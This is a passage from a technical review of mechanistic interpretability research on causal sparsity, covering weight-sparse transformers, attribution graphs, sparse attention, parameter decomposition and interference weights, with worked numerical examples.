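Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with ten hidden variables, which a randomly initialized neural network turned into 20 observed numbers. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data into hidden variables and reconstruct it, together with a model of how the hidden variables change and a graph. They allowed all arrows in the graph at first, then gradually lowered the limit on their number. To score the result, they paired each true variable with a learned one and averaged the absolute values of their correlations, so a perfect score is 1.

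In one data set, actions affected both the means and the variances of the hidden variables. Limiting the arrows raised the score from 0.70 to 0.98 and cut the share of possible arrows that were wrong in the learned graph from 80 to 3 percent. The model without the limit had mixed the hidden variables together but kept their information, since linear combinations of its variables predicted the true ones with an average correlation of 0.97.

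For these runs, the researchers set the limit to the true number of arrows, which nobody would know in a real application. In other experiments, a selection rule that doesn't use the true variables usually gave a reasonable limit, though not always the best one.

The method did less well when the assumption of sufficient influence didn't hold. With actions, the limit still raised the score from 0.62 to 0.86. With dependence over time and no actions, the limit didn't improve the score, and two older methods did better. This suggests that the assumption matters in practice, although the limit can still help without it.

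Another experiment used random graphs of different densities, in which each action had the same chance of affecting each variable.

| Chance of each arrow | Score without a limit | Score with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 20 percent | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 40 percent | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 60 percent | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 90 percent | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Graphs of medium density gave the best results, as expected from the criterion. At 10 percent density, about a third of the variables are unaffected by any action, so nothing separates them from the rest. At 90 percent, most variables are affected by nearly all the same actions.

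These experiments are a fair test of the theorem, but their data came from models built to resemble the ones the theorem describes. They show that the method can find a sparse graph when one exists, but they don't show that real images or networks contain one.

### Penalizing arrows and penalizing activity

Volodin independently developed a similar method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. In the thesis, Volodin argues that sparse features are neither necessary nor sufficient for interpretability, and proposes penalizing the arrows in the model's causal graph instead.

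The main example is a grid on which a player can move left, right, up or down. One description of the player's position uses a separate feature for each cell. Exactly one feature is active at a time, so activation is as sparse as it can be while still showing where the player is. But each feature depends on those of the neighboring cells and on several actions, so the causal graph for a five-by-five grid has well over a hundred arrows. This description also hides the fact that the player has two independent coordinates. Another description uses the coordinates themselves. If the numbering starts at 1, they are never zero, so activation is not sparse at all. But the graph has only six arrows, because each coordinate depends on its own previous value and on two of the four actions.

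Here the two penalties favor different descriptions, and the one with few arrows is clearly more useful for understanding how the game works. In this respect, the cell features resemble the lookup table for parity. Volodin grants that sparse features help when an observation can contain only one of several objects at a time.

A low arrow count means little unless something else limits how complicated the functions behind the arrows can be. Volodin also describes this loophole. One can number the cells from 1 to 25 and use that number as the only variable. It depends on its own past and on the four actions, so there are only five arrows, one fewer than with the coordinates, but the function that computes the next number is more complicated because it has to work out where each row ends. Volodin closes the loophole by limiting the size of the networks that compute these functions, because a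 network of fixed size can't follow this rule on an arbitrarily large grid. The theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues closes it by fixing the number of hidden variables and requiring a smooth inverse.

CauseOccam found the correct graph for a small grid. In another test, it received scrambled images of five counters, and each action raised one counter by 1. Volodin expected a model with one variable per counter, but CauseOccam learned variables for four of the counters and another for the number of steps taken so far. No information was missing, because the fifth counter equals the number of steps minus the sum of the other four. The learned graph was correct and had fewer arrows than the expected one, partly because the number of steps alone determines when the game ends.

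The method succeeded here, but the result complicates the case for using sparsity to find interpretable variables. The sparsest description was sensible, but it was not the one the game's designer had in mind, so someone who asked what the fifth counter was doing would have to calculate it from five other numbers. The method also sometimes got stuck on graphs with more arrows than necessary, even in a simple linear environment.

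### Applying the theorem to language models

A theorem like this would be valuable for finding the features of a language model, since sparse autoencoders can produce different dictionaries from the same activations. One could treat a layer's activations as the observations, the features as the hidden variables, and earlier tokens or layers as the past. But the synthetic experiments don't test whether a language model meets the theorem's assumptions, and some of those assumptions look doubtful.

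The theorem conflicts most obviously with superposition, because it doesn't allow more hidden variables than observed numbers. The results on sparse codes suggest that rare features might still be recoverable, but this theorem doesn't show that. It also assumes that, whatever the past, each hidden variable has a continuous distribution over all real numbers, which isn't true of a feature that is exactly zero on most tokens.

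Independence given the past is also questionable. If the past means the earlier tokens, two features of the current token, such as "begins with S" and "the word *short*", can depend on each other because both respond to the same word. If the past means the complete state of the earlier layers, the network computes the next layer from it deterministically, so the features can't vary once that state is given. A researcher would have to leave out part of the earlier state or add noise, and then justify that choice.

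Sufficient influence would be hard to verify because the true features are unknown. We also wouldn't know the right number of features or be able to fit their distribution exactly, as the theorem requires.

An advantage of language models is that researchers can run as many controlled experiments on them as they like. They could treat edits to the prompt as the observed actions, for example translating a sentence while keeping its topic the same. If each edit changed only a few features, and different edits changed different ones, the action-based version of the theorem would be the natural place to start. But translating a sentence changes its words, grammar and often its length, so it may change many features at once.

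## Causal sparsity inside a neural network

Once researchers have chosen a network's units, they can look directly for the arrows between them. But researchers use three definitions of an arrow, and the same network can look sparse under one and dense under another.

### Three definitions of an arrow

Depending on the definition, an arrow runs from unit s to unit t if

- the weight that connects s to t is not zero,
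- a very small change in s would change t on a given input, which means that the derivative of t with respect to s is not zero, or
- replacing the activation of s with some chosen value changes t by more than a threshold on a given input.

For the last two, the experimenter holds the other units fixed if the arrow is meant to show a direct effect.

A single neuron is enough to show that the two definitions differ. Let t = ReLU(p + 0.01q − r). On the first input, p = 2, q = 1 and r = 0, so t is 2.01. On the second, p = 1, q = 1 and r = 5, so the sum is negative and t is 0.

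| Unit | Weight | Derivative, first input | Change in t if set to zero, first input | Derivative, second input | Change in t if set to zero, second input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| q | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| r | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1.01 |

The weights give three arrows, and so do the derivatives on the first input. Ablation on that input, with a threshold of 0.1, gives only the arrow from p, because q has too little effect and r is already zero. On the second input, r keeps the neuron so far below zero that no tiny change could activate it, so the derivatives give no arrows. Ablation gives one, from r, which is surely the cause most people would name if asked why the neuron was inactive.

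A nonzero weight therefore guarantees very little about causal influence. Derivatives also need a threshold in practice, because many language models use smooth activation functions whose derivatives are almost never exactly zero.

The weights are the same for every input, so they give a global graph. Derivatives and ablations give a graph for each input, which researchers then have to combine. Keeping every arrow that matters on some input can produce a dense global graph even when each input's graph is very sparse. If a thousand inputs each use ten arrows and no two inputs share any, the global graph has 10,000. Averaging the effects keeps the graph small but can hide arrows, because an effect of +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half averages to zero.

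### Training with almost all weights at zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., OpenAI) uses the first definition. Each node is as small as possible: a neuron, a single channel in an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Every nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge.

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, trained on Python code, mostly with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels. Each training step ends by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The network starts dense, and the number of weights it may keep falls steadily over the first half of training. Updates also apply to the zeroed weights, so a weight can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

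The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each type of node, so the results do not come from weight sparsity alone. One part of the model, a table that predicts the next token from the current one, is deliberately dense so that the sparse weights do not have to memorize common pairs of tokens.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, it must end a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must follow a variable's name with either ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

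For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. They gave every node a switch. A node that is switched off stays at its mean activation over the training data, on every token of every prompt. An optimizer searched for switch settings that kept both the task loss and the number of nodes low. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the correct token. Before measuring the loss, they rescaled and shifted the pruned model's output scores, though they are not sure this step is principled.

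The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. Some of this reduction is automatic if size means the number of edges, because ten nodes feeding into ten others have 100 edges between them in a dense network but may have only a few in a sparse one. But the circuits also passed a test that does not depend on counting edges. Ablating only a circuit's few nodes, with the rest of the network intact, severely damaged performance on the task.

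Setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but raised the pretraining loss. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reduced both circuit size and loss.

### A circuit for closing quotation marks

Gao and colleagues also worked out three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these are not typical. The simplest has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and determines which quotation mark should end a string. The description below also draws on OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

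1. The opening quotation mark writes to the residual stream, using one channel if it is single and another if it is double.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it tells them apart.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key, which determines how much attention a token receives, and the second neuron's output as its value, which is the information the token passes on. The last token therefore attends mostly to the opening mark and receives its type.
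4. A positive value makes the model predict a double closing mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

A made-up example shows why the third step works. Suppose the attention score is 6 for the opening mark and 0 for each of ten other tokens. The opening mark receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 10), or about 98 percent, of the attention. If its value is +1 or −1 and the other tokens' values are zero, the last token receives about +0.98 or −0.98.

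This account treats the last token's query, the number that multiplies the keys, as a constant. When the researchers fixed the query at a constant on all the training data, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero, so the simplification is good but not perfect.

This circuit uses nine of the 41 edges connected to the two neurons and two attention channels. Because there are so few edges, the researchers hope that someone could find such a circuit from the wiring alone, without first choosing a task. Only some of the circuit's nodes have a single meaning throughout the training data.

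A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The average falls as the list gets longer, so the circuit should treat a long nested list as a flat one. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05.

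The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment also led the sparse model to close a flat list with two brackets. These predictions are better evidence of understanding than a low edge count, because they concern inputs the researchers did not use to find the circuit.

However, the six channels in this explanation have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components the researchers left out for simplicity add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without task data. The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, has 100 edges to the rest of the network, and they could only partly explain it.

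### Testing one weight at a time

The three circuits each show what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters across all the training text. They set one weight in an MLP layer to zero and recorded which predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short programs as proposed rules for where the weight matters.

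A rule had to pass two tests on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25 percent. The rule also could apply to at most half of all tokens. The table shows how many of the nonzero weights had a rule that passed reliably.

| Model | Share of nonzero weights |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python code | 15.0 percent |
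| Sparse model trained on stories | 9.6 percent |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5 percent |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4 percent |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. Sparsity made reliable rules about six times as common, but nine in ten of the sparse model's nonzero weights still had none. This may be partly because many weights have effects too small to measure well. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects had a reliable rule.

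### The cost of sparse weights, and bridges to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up the blocks. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks but only about 60 trillion of any other kind. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but conclude that weight-sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones.

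Researchers found it hard to keep weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge. So weight sparsity doesn't currently offer a way to build an interpretable frontier model.

A sparse model might still help explain existing dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected the two with "bridges" before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has one map that translates dense activations into sparse ones and another that translates them back. Training penalizes translation errors. It also includes runs that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalizes differences between their output and the dense model's.

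In one experiment, they gave a four-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark to indicate a single mark, then sent the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In a second experiment, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write the colon, but the effect was weaker.

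These results show that an understandable unit in the sparse model can control the dense model in a sensible way, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. Training rewards the sparse model for translating well, and it could do so even if the two models compute differently.

### Sparse feature circuits

Leaving the dense model's weights unchanged, as Jacobian sparse autoencoders do, takes less compute. These autoencoders use derivatives between features, while *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses intervention effects above a threshold.

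A causal graph of a language model can be built by placing sparse autoencoders throughout the model and treating their features as nodes. Each autoencoder's reconstruction error is also a node, so the graph includes the part of the activations that the features miss. Effects are measured on a chosen number, such as how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". The effect of a feature on the prompt "The teacher" is how much this preference changes when the feature is set to the value it has on "The teachers".

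Measuring this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every feature. A quick approximation multiplies the derivative by the change in activation, which estimates the effects of all the features at once. But it fails for the toy neuron on the second input, where r falls from 5 to 0. The derivative at 5 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, although the true effect is 1.01.

A slower method averages the derivative over ten points between the two values. If the points are 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 4.5, the derivative is −1 at the first three and zero at the rest, so the average is −0.3. Multiplying this by the change of −5 gives 1.5, which is too high but does show that r matters. Marks and colleagues use this method because the quick one underestimated effects in the earliest parts of the models.

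They average the effect of each node and edge over many prompts and keep those whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. This produces a graph for one task, which covers more than a single input but much less than everything the model does.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested its method, which finds circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, on subject-verb agreement. In Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In Gemma-2-2B, it took about 500 nodes, compared with about 50,000 neurons. But the comparison favors the features, because everything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct in an activation vector can count as a single "error node". Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The test also left out the first third of each circuit, because early layers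 mostly respond to specific words and the test sentences used different words from the sentences used to find the circuit.

The smaller circuits chosen for closer study, on sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have", had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, some detect where the relative clause ends, and others promote the matching verb form. This is a sensible algorithm, but each circuit, though small enough to read, accounted for only 21 percent of the model's performance.

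### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, draw a separate graph for every prompt. They replace a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. For an 18-layer model, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which were fairly hard ones that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence.

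To study one prompt, they add back the transcoder's errors and freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalization layers at their original values. The output then matches the original exactly, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

A = aₛ · w,

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w is the derivative of t's input with respect to aₛ while everything nonlinear stays frozen. If s has an activation of 2 and w is 0.5, the arrow contributes 1 to t. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so the graph accounts for that input completely.

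An arrow's strength is a derivative multiplied by an activation, so an inactive feature has no outgoing arrows. In the toy neuron, the arrow from r would have strength zero on the first input, even though its weight and its derivative are both −1. Sparse activations therefore make these graphs much smaller.

These graphs are still large. About 100 features are active on each token, and even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the share of the behavior it explains by 20 percent. The pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. They then group similar features by hand to get a diagram that a person can follow, so the final diagram is simple partly because of human judgment.

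One diagram shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, adds 36 and 59. One path works out the last digit from features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9", while other paths estimate the size of the sum. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98 with high confidence, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But when they suppressed the "ends in 9" features, it answered 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6. The experiment supports the existence of separate paths, but not every detail of how they work.

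The method also allows a comparison of per-input graphs with a global one. The product of the direction one feature writes and the direction another reads gives a fixed "virtual weight" between them. Because millions of features share the residual stream, nearly every pair has a nonzero virtual weight, and the weight can be large even if the two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. Many of the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

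Their partial solution multiplies each virtual weight V by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

V · E[aₜaₛ] / E[aₜ],

where E is the average over many inputs. If the features are never active together, the result is zero, however large V is. This made many more of the game feature's strongest connections understandable. But it also moved some tiny virtual weights near the top of the list, so the graph now depends heavily on which features tend to occur together in the data.

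Freezing the attention patterns leaves another gap, because the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extends the method to explain attention patterns as interactions between features. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have re-implemented the basic method, and a public library supports open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

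### Making attention sparse after training

An attention head can connect every token to every earlier one, which makes it hard to tell how information reached a given place. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) continues training an existing model so that it uses far fewer of these connections. The method puts a gate on each connection between two tokens. The gate opens with a probability that depends on the tokens' query and key, and it lets nothing through when closed. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while holding the model's loss close to a target.

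GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44 percent, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29. OLMo also performed about as well as before on a range of benchmarks.

The circuits for particular tasks became smaller too. Explaining 90 percent of GPT-2's preference for the correct answer in a copying task required 61 attention heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Across the tasks and models tested, the sparse models' circuits needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

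Sparse attention also simplified attribution graphs. In GPT-2, an arrow between two features passed through 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads, and computing a graph's attention effects took minutes instead of hours. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the effect from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model.

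This takes much less compute than training with sparse weights to get a sparse graph, and it works on a much larger model. But the sparsity is per input, because the gates depend on the tokens and different connections can open on every prompt. The weights are as dense as before. The training also changes the model, so a circuit found in the sparse version may not be the one the original used.

### Splitting weight matrices into simpler parts

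A dense weight matrix may also be a combination of simple parts. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each middle unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so the global graph becomes sparse without training from scratch. For single matrices, the method matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1 percent of the data, and its circuits needed fewer edges. In the largest model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, they replaced only one matrix at a time. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices at once only in GPT-2 Small, where they had to fine-tune the nonzero values to keep errors from building up.

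Parameter decomposition looks for parts that the network needs only on some inputs. It writes each matrix as a sum of "subcomponents", each of which reads a single direction and writes a single direction. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, define the causal importance of a subcomponent on an input as a number g between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay as it is. If g is 0, one should be able to multiply it by anything from 0 to 1 without changing the output. In general, the multiplier can be

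m = g + (1 − g)r,

for any r between 0 and 1. A second, smaller network learns to predict g for each input. Training pushes the values of g down, while requiring the output to stay the same for random choices of r.

The output must stay the same under every combination of these changes, not only when all the unimportant parts are removed at once. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant if we only tested removing them together. But removing only one changes the output by 5, so under this definition both are important. An explanation that left them out would give the right output but miss part of what the network computes.

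The 2025 method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This version includes multipliers chosen by an optimizer to do as much damage as possible, since random ones may miss the worst cases. It also puts an extra penalty on subcomponents that are important on many inputs.

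The method divided the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 ended up in use. On an average token, 205 of the subcomponents in use, or 2.1 percent, had an importance above zero. The next table shows how well the model worked with different parts of the decomposition. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it first reached the same loss.

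| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100 percent |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82 percent |
| Less important subcomponents reduced at random | 2.84 | 27 percent |
| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12 percent |

The 205 subcomponents preserve much of the model's behavior, but removing the others undoes the equivalent of most of its training. The decomposition is also only partly robust to deliberately damaging multipliers. After 20 steps of searching for the worst ones, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original predictions was 0.83, where zero means they are identical. After 160 steps, it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but they don't claim that this decomposition is robust enough.

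When each method was trained on its usual objective, parameter decomposition lost less performance than transcoders for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the objectives were matched, although the transcoders did worse than parameter decomposition when tested on an objective they had not been trained on.

This method minimizes something between activation sparsity and causal sparsity. Like activation sparsity, this quantity depends on how many parts are in use on one input. But a part counts as in use only if the output depends on it, so a strongly active part with no effect does not count. The quantity is therefore causal, but it counts mechanisms rather than the causal arrows between them. Two hundred important subcomponents could all affect one another, and the global graph of the 9,972 subcomponents across all inputs could be dense.

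The lookup table for parity would therefore score very well on this measure. On an input with an odd number of ones, it needs the incoming weights of only one of its 1,024 detectors, while the chain usually needs those of several gates. But the subcomponents have to add up to the network's weights, so the method shouldn't describe a chain as a lookup table just because the table would be sparser.

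It is uncertain whether the approach works on large models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai applied adversarial parameter decomposition to one matrix in each of three models in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026). They showed a language model four examples on which a subcomponent was important and one example from a different subcomponent, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The language model was right 37 percent of the time for subcomponents from GPT-2 small, but only 20 percent for Gemma-2-2B and 22 percent for Qwen-3-8B.

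The paper's own method scored 68, 62 and 57 percent. Ideally, the paper would have each part of the weights causally affect only a few activation features, or respond to only a few. But with 36,864 parts and as many features, checking this would require testing about 1.4 billion pairs at every training step. The method instead ties each part to one feature and switches the part on only when that feature is active. On Qwen-3-8B, removing the parts most relevant to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random parts, compared with 0.9 times for adversarial parameter decomposition.

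The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, who may not have found the best settings for the older one. They did try a more favorable way of counting when a subcomponent is important, but the older method's scores on the larger models stayed near chance. Their own method gets better results by reintroducing sparsely active features, so its parts depend on activation sparsity as well as on the weights.

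## How activation sparsity and causal sparsity depend on each other

A network can have sparse activations, a sparse causal graph, both or neither. Sparse activations do make attribution graphs smaller, because these graphs leave out inactive features.

### Keyboards and thermometers

Consider a layer with 100 input units and 100 output units, in which each output applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of the inputs. The inputs are either keys, of which someone presses exactly one at a time (1 if pressed, 0 if not), or thermometers, which always show positive temperatures. The weights can then produce any of these four networks:

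| | 100 of 10,000 possible arrows | All 10,000 arrows |
|---|---|---|
| One unit active on each side | Each output copies one key | Each output copies one key and subtracts all the others |
| All units active on each side | Each output copies one thermometer | Each output is a different weighted average of all the thermometers |

The lookup table for parity belongs with the network at the top right, and the chain of gates belongs with the one at the bottom left.

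The two keyboard networks have the same activations whenever someone presses a single key. If that key is key 7, output 7 is 1 in both networks. In the subtracting network, every other output has a sum of −1, which the ReLU sets to zero. The networks differ only if someone presses two keys at once, in which case the copying network has two active outputs and the subtracting network has none. Data from single key presses can't distinguish the two networks, so sparse activations can't be evidence of sparse wiring here.

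The two networks on the left have the same weights and differ only in their inputs, so the weights alone don't determine whether the activations are sparse.

### The k-squared bound

Activation sparsity does imply a weaker form of causal sparsity on any single input. An inactive unit contributes nothing to the next layer, so if k units are active on each side of a layer, at most k × k connections carry contributions between active units. With 16,000 units on each side, there are 256 million possible connections. If 32 units are active on each side, at most 1,024 of those connections matter on that input, or about four in every million.

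The bound covers only arrows between active units. It leaves out active units that keep others inactive, like the input r that held the toy neuron at zero in the discussion of ablation, and inactive units that would have an effect if activated. In the keyboard network that subtracts, the bound allows one arrow per input, although also pressing any of the other 99 keys would turn off the active output.

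The global graph can still be dense, because different inputs can use different arrows. Suppose that every input activates 32 random features on each side and that all active pairs interact. The probability that a given pair is active on a given input is then (32/16,000)², or 0.000004. After N inputs, the expected share of pairs that have interacted at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000004)ᴺ.

This is about 4 percent for 10,000 inputs, 63 percent for 250,000 and 98 percent for a million. A million tokens is only about ten novels of text, so the global graph could be almost complete even if activations were extremely sparse.

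The graph should fill more slowly with real features than with random ones, because the same pairs keep recurring. For *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik and colleagues counted active pairs in Pythia-410m, a small language model. Pairs that were active together at least once in 10,000 documents were active together 119 times on average, but the median was six, so a minority of frequent pairs accounted for most of the total. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) also reports that many pairs of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were never active together in millions of tokens. These observations make the 98 percent figure unrealistic, but they don't show that the global graph is small enough for anyone to read.

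Sparse wiring also limits how many units can be active. If each unit has arrows to at most c units in the next layer, and no unit is active without input from an active one, then k active units can activate at most kc units in the next layer. With 32 active units and five arrows from each, at most 160 of the next layer's 16,000 units can be active. But the limit grows to 800 one layer later and to 4,000 in the layer after that. The limit is also useless if the activity is dense to begin with, as with the thermometers.

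### Context-specific independence

*Graphical Models with Attention for Context-Specific Independence* (Zhou, Lehrach and colleagues, 2021) defines context-specific independence as independence that holds only when certain variables have certain values. Two variables can therefore be related in some situations but not in others. The paper traces the idea to 1996 work by Boutilier and coauthors, and notes that an ordinary graph can't express this kind of independence.

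The first example is a small gene network. The protein from gene A switches on gene B. When compound C is present, it modifies the protein, which then switches on gene D instead. B and D suppress each other. A has no direct relation to D when C is absent, and none to B when C is present. But an ordinary undirected graph has to cover both situations, so it connects every pair of the four variables.

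Zhou and colleagues also consider how a vision system groups pieces of a contour. In their example, one short piece had more than 800 possible continuations. But if it is part of a closed contour in a given image, it interacts with only two neighbors, and once we know which two, it is independent of all the other pieces. They represent this by giving each possible connection its own variable, which can be switched off.

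In a ReLU network, the set of active neurons acts as the context. Given that set, each active neuron is a linear function of its inputs, and each inactive neuron outputs zero. Sparse activations therefore give a network a lot of context-specific independence, even if its global graph has every possible arrow. The comparison is not exact, because the graphs in Zhou and colleagues' paper represent probabilistic dependence and have no arrows.

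The gene example also suggests that a dense global graph might still be easy to understand if a short rule determines which connections apply. All six connections are present, but C determines whether A acts on B or on D, so a reader who knows this rule can predict what happens in either situation. Without such a rule, a collection of per-input graphs is closer to a lookup table, since each graph explains one input and is little help in predicting what happens on the next.

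*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) uses a static graph to record the possible pathways between features and a dynamic graph to record the pathways active on a chosen piece of text.

### Interference weights

One might still expect good features to form a sparse global graph, because most concepts have little to do with one another. According to an attendee's notes from a talk about *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao said that the connections between transcoder features in successive layers are dense, and that this feels wrong because we expect relationships in the real world to be sparse.

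Superposition is one possible explanation. When a layer has more features than dimensions, some feature directions must overlap, and each overlap between unrelated features produces a nonzero virtual weight.

For example, suppose a network represents three features as directions in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the others, and the next layer only has to copy each feature. This needs only three arrows of weight 1, one per feature. But each direction has an overlap of −0.5 with each of the other two, so the network also has six arrows of weight −0.5, for a total of nine.

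If only the first feature is active, the sums in the next layer are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the copy is perfect. If the first two are active, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both copies have half their proper strength. The six extra arrows therefore cause no error while features are active one at a time. This is a milder version of the keyboard network that subtracts. Sparse activations can lead to dense wiring because, when features are rarely active together, the network can let their directions overlap with little error, and the overlap creates the extra arrows.

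Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied larger networks of this kind, including one that represents 100 features in 20 dimensions. They discuss defining an interference weight either as the difference between the weight in the compressed network and the ideal weight in a larger network with room for every feature, or as a weight that the network would do no worse without.

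In two training runs of the same toy network from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. Comparing runs would be a convenient way to tell the two kinds of weight apart, but it may be hard to apply to a large model, which is expensive to train twice. Discarding small weights isn't a reliable alternative, because in a more complicated toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, many useful weights were no larger than the interference weights.

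Turner and colleagues looked for interference in a real but tiny language model, with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They used a transcoder to describe its MLP layer and wrote out the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and predictions. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" favors "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. A smaller weight favors "E", which correctly completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE.

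They then estimated how much each weight affects the model's predictions and removed the least effective ones. The loss was about 3.33 at the end of training. Removing 70 percent of the weights raised it by only about 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, and the best ones had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

However, many useful weights remained. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent lowered the loss on average, although many of these effects were too small to be certain. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4 percent of the weights could supply 90 percent of the total benefit, and 13.6 percent could supply 99 percent. Even 2.4 percent is about 8 million weights, more than twice the number of parameters in the original model.

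Interference therefore explains only part of the density. Turner and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from using the wrong units, since the same model can be dense in one description and sparse in another. Some of their transcoder's features were polysemantic, which supports this view. But the model's computation may also simply be dense, and their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

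### How Jacobian sparse autoencoders work

If density depends on the choice of features, an autoencoder can be trained to learn features with few connections. Jacobian sparse autoencoders do this for an MLP layer by limiting the number of active features and penalizing connections between input and output features. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives measuring how much a tiny change in each input feature would change each output feature.

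The method trains two autoencoders together, one on the layer's inputs and one on its outputs. For each token, a training step works as follows:

1. The input autoencoder encodes the activations that enter the MLP layer and keeps the k largest features, usually 32.
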